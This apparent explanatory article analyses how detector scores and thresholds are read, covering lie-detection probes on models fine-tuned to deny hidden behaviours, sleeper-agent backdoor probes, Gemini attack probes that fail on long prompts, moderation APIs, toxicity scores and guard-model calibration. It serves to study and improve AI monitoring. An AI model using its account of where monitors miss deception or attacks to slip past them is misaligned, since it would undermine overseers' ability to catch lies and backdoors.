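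According to Cooney and colleagues, the original team had already warned that the choice of threshold was very unstable. Small changes, such as taking activations from a different layer, led to large changes in recall.

### Detectors on models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues then tested the Apollo probe and three other detectors on two kinds of lying. In the first, system prompts induced models to give false answers to trivia questions that they could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models to have hidden behaviours and deny them, producing 13 models. One treats every user as a woman. It uses feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. Whether every such denial is a lie depends on what the model believes.

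Two of the other detectors use follow-up questions. The Did-You-Lie probe reads activations while the model answers a question such as "did you lie in the last message?" The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the reply and uses the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each. For these two detectors and the Apollo probe, the researchers set thresholds so that each detector flagged 1% of the model's replies to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The table gives median results and includes the untrained Qwen models for comparison.

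| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector is a judge model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the suspect model's written reasoning and reply, then rates from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the model lied. The researchers chose a cut-off of 8 by judgment, without tuning it on data. The detector's balanced accuracy on the trained models was 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning.

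The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 is close to the 0.50 of random guessing, but its AUROC of 0.75 shows that its scores still contained some information. A calculation that assumes normal distributions suggests that a threshold with exactly the intended false positive rate of 1% would have done little better than the one the researchers used. If two normal distributions have the same spread and an AUROC of 0.75, their means are 0.95 standard deviations apart. At a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate is then 8.5%, and balanced accuracy is (8.5% + 99%) / 2, or about 0.54.

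On the same curves, the highest balanced accuracy any threshold could give is 0.68. Moving the threshold could therefore recover part of the loss, but it would mean flagging about 32% of honest replies. The rest of the fall from 0.85 would remain, because the probe separated lies from honest replies less well on the trained models.

The normal curves are only a rough guide. With an AUROC of 0.91, they imply a balanced accuracy of at most 0.83, but the Apollo probe reached 0.85 on prompted lies. The table's figures are also medians, so the balanced accuracy and AUROC in a row may come from different models. Still, the Did-You-Lie probe shows that AUROC and a strict threshold rule do not determine balanced accuracy. It had the same median AUROC as the Apollo probe on the trained models, and the researchers set its threshold by the same rule, yet its balanced accuracy was 0.65. Under the normal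 curves, a balanced accuracy that low would require a false positive rate of at least 13%. Either the threshold flagged far more honest answers in these tests than in Alpaca, or the scores did not follow the normal curves.

The researchers retrained the three detectors for each model, but they set the thresholds using replies to ordinary instructions and tested the detectors on answers to direct questions about hidden behaviour. They had also chosen each detector's layer and other settings using a separate set of prompted trivia lies, which may have made the detectors better at catching prompted lies.

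To test whether fine-tuning caused the poor results, Cooney and colleagues took a Qwen model without fine-tuning and gave it the instructions they had used to create the models with a secret about the user's gender. The Apollo probe did just as badly, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68, so it had trouble with this kind of denial even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90, so its worse results on the fine-tuned models probably did come from the fine-tuning.

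### Long prompts and other changes of input

Google DeepMind set the threshold for each Gemini probe using two sets of short prompts, one of attacks and one of ordinary prompts that did not involve coding. The researchers deliberately used different kinds of prompts in the final tests so that the thresholds would not be fitted to the test data. The table shows the results for three probes, the first two of which had no long prompts in their training data.

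| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Sum of 20 maximum scores | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

The second probe has 20 sets of weights. It takes the highest token score for each set and adds up the results. It did about as well as the attention probe on short attacks, but both failed on long prompts. The attention probe missed most attacks and flagged no harmless prompts, as if its threshold were too high. The second probe caught every attack but also flagged most of the harmless prompts, as if its threshold were too low.

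A separate threshold for long prompts might therefore help both probes. How much it would help depends on whether long attacks still score higher than long harmless prompts, which error rates at a single threshold cannot show. Long prompts may also be harder to classify by any method. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model, to classify the same prompts directly, with no adjustable threshold. It missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, missed 8.58% of short attacks and 6.06% of long ones.

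Training on long prompts largely solved the attention probe's problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Some prompts in these data have about a million tokens, and their activations do not all fit in the training chips' memory. Kramár and colleagues therefore preferred the windowed attention probe, which handled long prompts fairly well after training on short ones.

Neither solution worked for every change of input. The researchers also tested the probes on conversations that begin harmlessly and turn into a request for an attack over several messages. The attention probe with long prompts in its training data missed 29.34% of these, and the windowed attention probe missed 26.25%, though both had missed fewer than 10% of the short attacks.

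## What a positive label tells its reader

The chance that a positive label is correct, its positive predictive value, depends on the base rate as well as on the detector's true and false positive rates.

### How often a flag is right

Let b be the base rate. Real positives that the detector flags make up a share b × TPR of all inputs, and negatives that it flags make up (1 − b) × FPR. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the first share divided by the total share of flagged inputs:

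PPV = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

This is Bayes' rule applied to a flag. For the 100 invented requests at the start, it gives 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or 67%, the same as in the table.

The sleeper-agent probes that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 show what happens when the category is rare. Their results are unusually good, with an AUROC near 99%. At a false positive rate of 1%, the main probe caught 89.5% of the inputs that set off the hidden policy. The table shows what the probe would flag among a million inputs at three thresholds if 1 in 1,000 inputs set off the policy.

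| FPR | TPR | Correct flags | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.8% | 968 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 89.5% | 895 | 9,990 | 8.2% |
| 0.1% | 25.6% | 256 | 999 | 20.4% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, about 11 flags in 12 are false alarms. A reader told that the probe is "99% accurate" could easily assume that most flags are correct.

The flag is still strong evidence. Before the flag, the odds that an input is positive are 1 to 999. The flag multiplies those odds by TPR / FPR, here about 89, which raises the probability from 0.1% to 8.2%. For half of all flags to be right, the ratio would have to be 999, so even a probe that caught every positive would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%. Raising recall from 89.5% to 100%, while still flagging 1% of the negatives, would increase the positive predictive value only to 9.1%.

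With the same threshold, the positive predictive value would be 91% if 1 input in 10 were positive, and 99% if half were. A developer who tests a probe on equal numbers of positives and negatives may therefore see almost no wrong flags, then deploy it where most flags are wrong. This calculation assumes that the true and false positive rates stay the same after deployment, but they often change.

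### Reporting results at low false positive rates

AUROC hides this problem. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. False positive rates below 1% take up only the first hundredth of the horizontal axis, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. If one probe caught 90% of positives in that region and another caught almost none, their AUROCs could still differ by less than 0.01, provided their curves matched everywhere else. Yet monitoring for rare events requires a false positive rate in that region, because otherwise false alarms would far outnumber real cases.

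Researchers who study privacy attacks, which try to extract personal facts from trained models, ran into this problem earlier. Suppose an attack reveals a secret with certainty for 1 person in 1,000 and guesses at random for everyone else. Its AUROC is about 0.5005, barely above chance, but the attack seriously breaches the privacy of the people it exposes. Another attack could have the same AUROC by doing very slightly better than chance on everyone, without exposing anyone in particular. Researchers in that field responded by reporting the true positive rate at fixed, very low false positive rates.

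For detectors of deception or sabotage, the equivalent is to report the true positive rate at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to draw the ROC curve with logarithmic axes, which give the range from 0.1% to 1% as much room as the range from 1% to 10%. This also makes probes easier to compare. If a new probe raises the AUROC from 99% to 99.2%, it is hard to know what has improved, but the improvement is obvious if it raises the true positive rate from 25.6% to 60% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

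Measuring false-positive rates this low takes a lot of data. With 1,000 negatives, a rate of 0.1% is a single false alarm, so the estimate depends on one input. A stricter threshold also isn't always better, because it can miss more positives. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the sleeper-agent probe would miss 744 of the 1,000 positives in a million inputs, and an operator who has time to check 10,000 false alarms might prefer the looser threshold.

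### Flags and scores in moderation services

Moderation services usually return a yes-or-no flag along with the scores, but programs tend to use the flag. OpenAI advises developers to use the "flagged" field for a first-pass decision and the scores for logging, audit trails or review queues. The company's guide has sample programs in five languages for checking a model's reply. Four of them print only the flags, so a developer who copies one of those won't see the scores.

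Even a correct flag may not mean what a reader expects. OpenAI warns that a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content. Someone who counts flagged replies to measure how often a model did something harmful would therefore count some refusals too.

Developers who look at the scores often have trouble interpreting them. In a forum thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer describes an image that OpenAI's service flagged although its highest score was 0.35, for violence. The developer considered overriding any flag with a score below 0.5, and asked whether 0.5 for sexual content meant "basically pornography or a woman in a short skirt". OpenAI defines the score as the model's confidence, so it doesn't measure how explicit an image is. A picture of a short skirt might score 0.5, and so might a pornographic picture too dark to make out. Another user replied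 that the real thresholds are unpublished and clearly not 0.5.

In a second thread, *Moderations endpoint result is not flagged True as expected*, someone expected a flag for text that scored 0.298 for violence and got none. If both people used the same version of the model, the threshold for violence would be between 0.298 and 0.35, but they may have used different versions. OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the model, so developers may have to readjust any rule based on the scores.

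Google's Gemini interface returns a probability level along with a yes-or-no field called "blocked". Its settings have names such as "Block few" and "Block most". A developer might choose "Block few" hoping to stop only the worst content, but Google defines it as blocking content with a high probability of being unsafe. Very violent text could get through if the classifier was unsure whether it was unsafe. Google's cloud service also deletes the text of a blocked response, so the developer can't check the label against it.

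In *Score definitions*, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a content filter's "severity score" as one of six values from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly the content matches the definition of a category. AWS says the score does not measure how sure the model is. For personal data, such as a name or phone number, the service returns a confidence score instead. A developer who switches from OpenAI to AWS and keeps a threshold of 0.8 therefore changes its meaning from "the model is fairly confident that this is an insult" to "this closely matches the definition of an insult". Neither means that the insult is serious. The model can also misjudge how closely a text matches, so a severity score of 0.8 does not show how likely the detector is to be wrong.

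### Toxicity as a share of readers

The best-documented misreadings involve Perspective, a service from Google subsidiary Jigsaw that supplies scores to the comment filter described earlier. According to Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, publishers can use the scores to give commenters feedback, help moderators review comments or let readers filter them. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive someone out of the conversation.

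Perspective's score is meant to estimate how likely a reader is to see a comment as toxic. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) explains that a score of 0.7 means 7 in 10 people would see it that way. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) gives the same interpretation, but only as an approximation. The score therefore doesn't measure how strongly readers object. A crude insult might score high because nearly everyone would call it toxic, even if few were much bothered by it.

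A vicious remark can also get a low score if many readers miss its meaning. *How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023) cites a sentence saying that the United States has finally "cut bait on the occultist blood suckers". Fifty-four crowdworkers gave it an average toxicity score of only 0.33. The sentence contains no swearing, and a reader has to recognise the old slander against Jews to see how hostile it is.

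Researchers often define the score as a probability but then read it as a measure of severity. *Characterization of Political Polarized Users Attacked by Language Toxicity on Twitter* (2024) calls the score a probability and continues, "The higher the score is, the more toxic the input text is." *How toxic is antisemitism?* reports that several studies have used a score of at least 0.8 for "severe toxicity", another of Perspective's categories, to pick out particularly toxic texts. That category does refer to a stronger kind of toxicity, but 0.8 is still the likelihood that a reader would put the text in it. Reading the score as severity may do little harm in a large sample, because comments that more people find toxic are probably worse on average. It matters more when someone ranks two comments or two users, as the sentence about "blood suckers" shows.

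Averaging scores across categories causes a further problem. OpenAI's *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) averaged the scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, threat and insult "to show total toxicity". *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) averaged five categories in a similar way. A politely worded death threat might score 0.8 for toxicity, 0.4 for severe toxicity, 0.9 for threat and 0.1 for insult, an average of 0.55. Some crude name-calling might score 0.95, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.95, an average of 0.59, which makes it "more toxic" than the death threat. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the average is the share of the four categories that a typical reader would apply to the comment. Comments that are offensive in several ways therefore average higher, and a threat averages lower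 if it isn't also an insult.

### Whether the toxicity score is a probability at all

Even people who don't mistake Perspective's score for a measure of severity disagree about what it means. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, argued that the score could be read as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and concluded that the score does not correspond to prevalence, severity or agreement among annotators. Jigsaw had calibrated it on a dataset in which half of the texts were toxic, far more than in most real discussions.

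A toxicity score fitted to a dataset can be an accurate probability for texts drawn from that dataset, but it will usually be too high where toxic comments are rarer, unless someone corrects it for the new base rate. Hartmann and colleagues found that Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while its instructions to annotators require only one of the two.

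Some scores are wrong however they are interpreted. In slides hosted by Data Council, Jigsaw lists "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" as a false positive with a score of 0.82. Nobody would expect 82% of readers to find that toxic. Jigsaw attributed such scores to training data in which identities that people often attack appeared mostly in toxic comments. The comment filter, at its default threshold of 0.8, would reject the announcement, and a person who saw only the rejection would have no reason to suspect that the word "gay" had contributed to it.

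Scores also vary with language. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, tested a polite comment whose writer contributes his story "as a gay man" to a debate. In AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google*, the comment scores 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French. Hartmann and colleagues cite an insult that scored 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English. With one threshold for all languages, the label would partly reflect the language someone wrote in.

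### Counting outputs above 0.5

Gehman and colleagues used these scores to measure toxicity in text written by language models. They split each of 100,000 sentences from the web in half and used the first halves as prompts. They labelled any text that scored above 0.5 as toxic. A model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, and the researchers recorded whether at least one reached 0.5. For GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, this happened with 48% of the non-toxic prompts.

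For 48% of harmless prompts, Perspective flagged at least one of GPT-2's 25 continuations as toxic, which doesn't mean that GPT-2 answers harmless prompts with toxic text about half the time. If every continuation had the same independent chance of a flag, a chance of 2.6% would be enough to produce the 48%, since 1 − 0.974^25 is about 0.48. Many of those flags could also be mistakes. When three of the researchers judged 100 GPT-2 texts themselves, they agreed with Perspective's labels 80% of the time, compared with 88% for 100 texts from the web. These figures don't show how many of the disagreements were false alarms. Even if false alarms are rare, 25 attempts give them many chances to occur, though the effect is smaller if they cluster on a few prompts.

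Counting also ignores how far each score is from the threshold. Suppose model A writes 100 replies that all score 0.51. Model B writes 90 that score 0.49 and 10 that score 0.95. The rule labels all of model A's replies toxic but only 10% of model B's. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a typical reader would find 51 of model A's replies toxic and about 54 of model B's.

A fixed threshold can also change its meaning when a company retrains its detector. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the same prompts with Perspective in February 2023. At the same threshold of 0.5, 11,676 prompts were labelled toxic, down 46% from 21,744 in the original scores, which dated from before September 2020. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed the other way. The new scores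 may well be better, but anyone comparing an old toxicity rate with a new one would partly be measuring Jigsaw's updates.

Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the replies of 37 models in the published rankings of HELM, a benchmark that compares many language models. HELM had scored each model's replies when the model joined and left those results unchanged. After the rescoring, 13 of the models had a different share of toxic replies, and 24 changed places in the ranking. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, rose from 35th to 23rd because its share of toxic replies fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced HELM, had acknowledged that its notion of toxicity was only as good as its way of measuring it, but a ranking doesn't include that caveat.

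The labels then spread to other systems. Hartmann and colleagues describe researchers who used Perspective to label training data, trained models on those labels and tested the models with Perspective. The researchers used thresholds such as 0.7, often unreported, to turn the scores into labels that counted as correct answers for the next system. A model that had learned Perspective's mistakes would do well on such a test.

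Some developers also removed whatever Perspective flagged from the text they used to train language models. Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English and writing by or about gay and transgender people, so these filters removed more of that writing. A developer who receives the filtered text cannot see what was removed or how close its score was to the threshold.

Old labels will soon be even harder to check, because Perspective will close after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, but nobody will be able to use it to score new ones.

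### Percentages from AI-text detectors

AI-text detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Teachers use them on student essays, employers on job applications and conference organisers on peer reviews. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* that the people affected often cannot inspect or contest the result.

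Suppose a detector shows an instructor "92% AI". The number might be the estimated probability that a model wrote the essay, the share of sentences that look machine-written, or a score with no fixed meaning. A share of sentences doesn't give the chance that the finding is correct, and a probability may be based on test data in which half the texts were machine-written, which may not be true of the instructor's class. An instructor who takes the number as proof of cheating is treating it as a fact about who wrote the essay.

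Results for peer reviews show how wrong that could be. Dugan and colleagues tested several detectors on reviews by humans and by various language models. At a false positive rate of 1%, they found the following for reviews written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| ReMoDetect | 99.4% | 89.6% |
| Binoculars | 95.7% | 34.5% |
| SpecDetect | 92.2% | 29.4% |
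| Fast-DetectGPT | 81.0% | 10.6% |

Suppose GPT-4o wrote 200 of a conference's 10,000 reviews, and people wrote the rest. Binoculars would flag 69 of the machine-written reviews and 98 of the human ones. If the organisers accused every flagged reviewer, most of the accusations would be false. With ReMoDetect, about 179 accusations would be right and 98 wrong, so about a third of the people accused would still be innocent.

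An unflagged review may still be machine-written. Binoculars flagged 99.1% of reviews by another model, Llama 3.1 70B, at the same false positive rate, so how likely it is to flag a machine-written review depends heavily on which model wrote it, which the organisers are unlikely to know.

### How people use the scores they see

The experimental evidence that displaying the score helps is not very encouraging. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) compared four ways of presenting an AI system's uncertainty to people who made a decision, saw the system's suggestion and could then change their minds. In the groups that saw no confidence figure, the raw probability or a calibrated probability, people's switching to the system's answer showed no significant relationship with the system's confidence. Each of these three tests used only about 75 to 105 cases, so they could have missed a modest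 effect. People over-relied on wrong suggestions with all four presentations.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that an AI system's certainty had a small effect on participants' confidence in their own decisions. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average confidence was about 5.9 when the system was highly certain and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was not. Explaining the system's verdict or its uncertainty made no overall difference to their confidence.

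How people give their own answers may matter more. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which people made recommendations with help from an AI system. Those who had to state a probability performed much better than those who had to choose yes or no. The result concerns the answers people give rather than the information they see, but it fits the idea that a yes-or-no answer discards useful knowledge. A reviewer passing a case to a colleague might therefore do better to write "about 60% likely to be a threat" than to tick a box.

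### The case for yes-or-no labels

Still, a website either publishes a comment or holds it back, and a model either answers a request or refuses. A score of 0.6 can lead to something in between, such as a warning or escalation to a person, but somebody has to decide which scores lead to which action. If the detector's operator doesn't set a threshold, each moderator will apply their own. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* notes that no fixed rule connected participants' probabilities with their yes-or-no decisions. Two moderators given the same score could easily treat the same comment differently, and so could one moderator on different days.

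A published threshold makes decisions more consistent and lets others check them. An auditor can verify that the software followed the rule "hold any comment that scores 0.8 or more" and count the mistakes. True and false positive rates are calculated from labels, so they require a threshold. Besides the label, the auditor needs the score, the threshold and the version of the detector. Salesforce's *Access Models API with Apex* describes an interface that returns a toxicity flag and stores it with the score information in an audit trail. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the texts, their scores and the date of scoring, so that others can tell whether two results are comparable.

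Such records still don't show why a particular text got its score. To make individual decisions easier to check, Dugan and colleagues built AI-text detectors from sparse autoencoder features with written descriptions, keeping only features whose descriptions predicted their activity reasonably well. An instructor could then see which features contributed most to a flag and judge whether they were a fair reason to suspect the student. One such detector had an F1 of 0.92 on a set of unfamiliar texts, compared with 0.75 for an ordinary neural detector, so a detector that people can inspect need not be less accurate.

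The most practical argument for labels is that reviewers have too little time to weigh every score. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann and colleagues. If 1% of those led to a review and each review took 30 seconds, reviewing them would take more than 5,000 eight-hour shifts a day. Pozzobon and colleagues add that reading toxic material all day can cause lasting psychological harm, which is another reason to limit what people have to read. With a yes-or-no label, a program can handle most cases and leave reviewers a number they can finish. The share of their time spent on real cases then depends on the positive predictive value of the flags. At 8%, a reviewer reads about 12 flagged inputs for each real case, and at 20%, about 5.

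## Calibrating scores so that they can be read as probabilities

Positive predictive value is an average over everything a detector flags. A reviewer deciding which of two flagged requests to read first needs a probability for each, and the scores provide this only if they are calibrated.

### What calibration means

Let S be the score a detector gives an input for "unsafe", and let Y be 1 if the input is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The detector is calibrated if, for every score s,

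P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

The left side is the share of inputs scoring s that are unsafe. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on correcting imperfect measurements, calls this share m(s) and shows that replacing every score s with m(s) gives calibrated scores. If 30% of requests that score 0.8 are unsafe, m(0.8) is 0.3, and a developer who knew this could report 0.3 instead. Nobody knows m exactly, so recalibration methods estimate it from data.

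A calibrated detector can still be useless. Of the 100 invented requests at the start, 20 were unsafe. A program that gave each of them a score of 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

Studies of guard models often define calibration slightly differently, using confidence, the probability a guard gives to the label it chooses. With a threshold of 0.5, a request that scores 0.1 for "unsafe" gets the label "safe" with a confidence of 0.9. Liu and colleagues call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every p, a share p of the labels it gives with confidence p are correct.

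### Expected calibration error

Few inputs have exactly the same confidence, so researchers group similar values into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of labels in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here N is the total number of labels, n_b is the number in bin b, acc(b) is the share of those that are correct, and conf(b) is their average confidence. The table gives an invented example with 100 labels and three bins.

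| Confidence | Labels | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.67 | 20 | 0.60 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.67–0.83 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.83–1.00 | 50 | 0.98 | 43 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.10. The detector is overconfident, because its confidence is higher than its accuracy in every bin. The ECE does not show this, because it ignores the direction of each gap.

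### What the average hides

The ECE depends on how researchers draw the bins. A detector might assign 50 labels with a confidence of 0.85 and get 48 right, then assign another 50 with a confidence of 0.95 and get 42 right. If one bin holds all 100 labels, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the ECE is 0. If each group has its own bin, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.11 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.11.

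Bins with too few labels cause the opposite error, making a calibrated detector look miscalibrated. If a calibrated detector has a confidence of about 0.8 in every label and each bin holds only one label, the gap between confidence and accuracy is about 0.2 for a correct label and 0.8 for a wrong one. About 80% of the labels are correct, so the ECE is about 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, when it should be close to 0.

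Liu and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into 15 bins of equal width. The top bin starts at 0.933, so most of an overconfident guard's labels can fall into it. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) instead uses bins that each hold the same number of predictions, so the bins are narrower where predictions are crowded.

Calculating ECE over both labels together can also hide errors. If a guard gives 100 requests a score of 0.9 for "unsafe" and 80 of them are unsafe, it is overconfident. If it gives another 100 requests a score of 0.1 and all of them are safe, it is underconfident that they are safe. Its confidence in the label it chose is 0.9 for all 200 requests, and 180 of the labels are correct, so the ECE is 0. But a moderator who sees only the flagged requests will find that 20% are harmless, twice the 10% expected from their scores.

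When the category is rare, the flags hardly affect the ECE. At a false positive rate of 1%, the sleeper-agent probe described above would flag about 1.1% of inputs, and 8.2% of those flags would be correct. If the probe gave every flagged input a confidence of 0.9, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be 0.82 for those inputs, but it would add only 0.009 to the ECE. The probe could therefore have an ECE below 1% even though more than nine in ten of its flags were wrong.

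The ECE also barely distinguishes a confident mistake from an extremely confident one. Suppose 10 of a detector's 1,000 labels are wrong, each with a confidence of 0.90. If the confidence in those errors rose to 0.9999 within the same overconfident bin, the ECE would rise by only 0.001. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is more sensitive to this change. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct label. A wrong label with a confidence of 0.90 contributes −ln(0.1), or 2.3, and one at 0.9999 contributes 9.2.

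*Safety Reconstructed* reports a real case of this, in which Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had almost the same average ECE (12.7% and 12.6%) but average NLLs of 1.69 and 0.50. Llama Guard 4 must have given some correct labels extremely low probabilities. The paper also measures the overconfident error rate, the share of all examples that a guard labels wrongly with confidence above 90%. In the three-bin example, this rate would be 7% if all seven errors in the last row had confidence above 90%.

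### How well calibrated guard models are

Liu and colleagues made the first broad measurement of guard model calibration, covering nine models and 12 benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) for prompts, 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, 11.4%. The researchers note that an ECE above 10% usually counts as poor. Several guards assigned confidence above 90% to most of their labels. The guards generally missed harmful content more often than they raised false alarms, so much of the misplaced confidence was in the label "safe".

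An average can also hide large differences between benchmarks. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 harmful prompts, and 33.8% on a set of prompts from OpenAI.

The researchers also tested the guards on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on these prompts but an ECE of 34.9%. Overconfidence alone cannot explain both figures, because an F1 of 92.8% means that at most about 13% of the labels were wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more than that share to the ECE. Either WildGuard was underconfident in many correct labels, or the researchers calculated the two figures differently.

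By 2026, some guards had lower average errors. *Safety Reconstructed* introduced LLaDA-Guard, which hides some of a text's words and estimates how likely they are, first given the label "safe" and then given "unsafe". The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability. By default, the model uses three sets of hidden words for each label, so each verdict takes six estimates.

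LLaDA-Guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) over seven test sets was 8.75%, compared with 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 10.9% for WildGuard and 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard was less well calibrated than Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI's prompts, where its ECE was 16.0% and Llama Guard 3's was 7.1%. The paper plots the overconfident error rates without listing the figures, but LLaDA-Guard's rate is among the lowest and Qwen3Guard's is substantially higher.

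The two studies used different test sets, so the fall from 14.4% to 8.75% does not show how much guard models improved between them. Published figures can differ even for the same guard and benchmark. Liu and colleagues reported an ECE of 19.8% for WildGuard on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, while *Safety Reconstructed* reported 8.0%. For the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's prompts, *Safety Reconstructed* reported an ECE of 28.8%, while Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) reported 4.5% in *UNIGUARD*. *Safety Reconstructed* ran Qwen3Guard in its "strict" mode, which may account for part of that difference.

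### Temperature scaling

Developers can often recalibrate a finished detector without retraining it. Most methods require labelled validation data, because scores on training data tend to be too good. Developers also need a second set to check the result. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of probes that predict whether a model's medical answers are correct, used half of its held-out data for recalibration and the other half for checking.

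Temperature scaling divides the logits by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax. For a guard with two labels, the new score is

1 / (1 + exp(−(u − s) / T))

where u and s are again the logits of "unsafe" and "safe". The developer tries different values of T on the labelled examples and keeps the one with the lowest NLL. A temperature above 1 moves scores toward 0.5, and one below 1 moves them toward 0 or 1.

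A temperature of 2 replaces a score's odds with their square root. A score of 0.98 has odds of 49 to 1, which become 7 to 1, or a score of 0.875. A score of 0.75 becomes 0.63, and 0.02 becomes 0.125.

Temperature scaling changes no labels when the threshold is 0.5. Dividing u − s by a positive T does not change its sign, so scores above 0.5 stay above it, scores below stay below, and a score of exactly 0.5 stays the same. The scores also keep their order, so the AUROC does not change.

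Temperature scaling changes the effect of any threshold other than 0.5. With a temperature of 2, a request needs an original score of 0.988 to reach 0.9 after scaling, so an operator who keeps a threshold of 0.9 will flag fewer requests than before.

A single temperature can be enough to calibrate a detector that is simply overconfident. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that scaling by one temperature reduced ResponseGuard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. The paper does not specify which data were used to fit the temperature. If they were the test data, 1.5% is probably too low.

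*Safety-Flag* (2026) gives stronger evidence. It used four general-purpose language models as moderators, fitted a temperature on a random half of the data and measured the ECE on the other half, repeating this 20 times. Average ECE fell the most for Mistral-7B, from 19.8% to 3.5%, and the least for Qwen2.5-32B, from 12.5% to 3.8%. The average temperatures were between 5.7 and 8.1, so the original scores were far too extreme. At a temperature of 6, a score of 0.999 becomes 0.76.

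In that test, both halves came from the same data. Liu and colleagues instead fitted each guard's temperature on the 450 prompts in XSTest and applied it to all the other benchmarks. Llama Guard's average ECE for prompts fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%, and MD-Judge's for responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. The researchers also fitted the temperature on 100 training examples from one benchmark, WildGuardMix. This lowered Llama Guard's ECE on that benchmark's test prompts from 28.6% to 19.9%, while the temperature from XSTest lowered it only to 26.0%.

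### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling cannot correct a detector that leans toward one label. If only 20% of the requests that score 0.5 are unsafe, those requests will still score 0.5 at any temperature. Platt scaling adds a constant that can correct this:

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × x + b)))

The developer chooses a and b to make the labels in the held-out data as likely as possible. The input x can be any number, so the method suits the raw scores of probes. With a = 0.5 and b = −2, for example, raw scores of 0, 4 and 8 become 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88.

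The input can also be the log-odds of an existing probability. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses this version because setting a = 1 and b = 0 leaves a calibrated score unchanged. Temperature scaling is then the special case where a = 1/T and b = 0.

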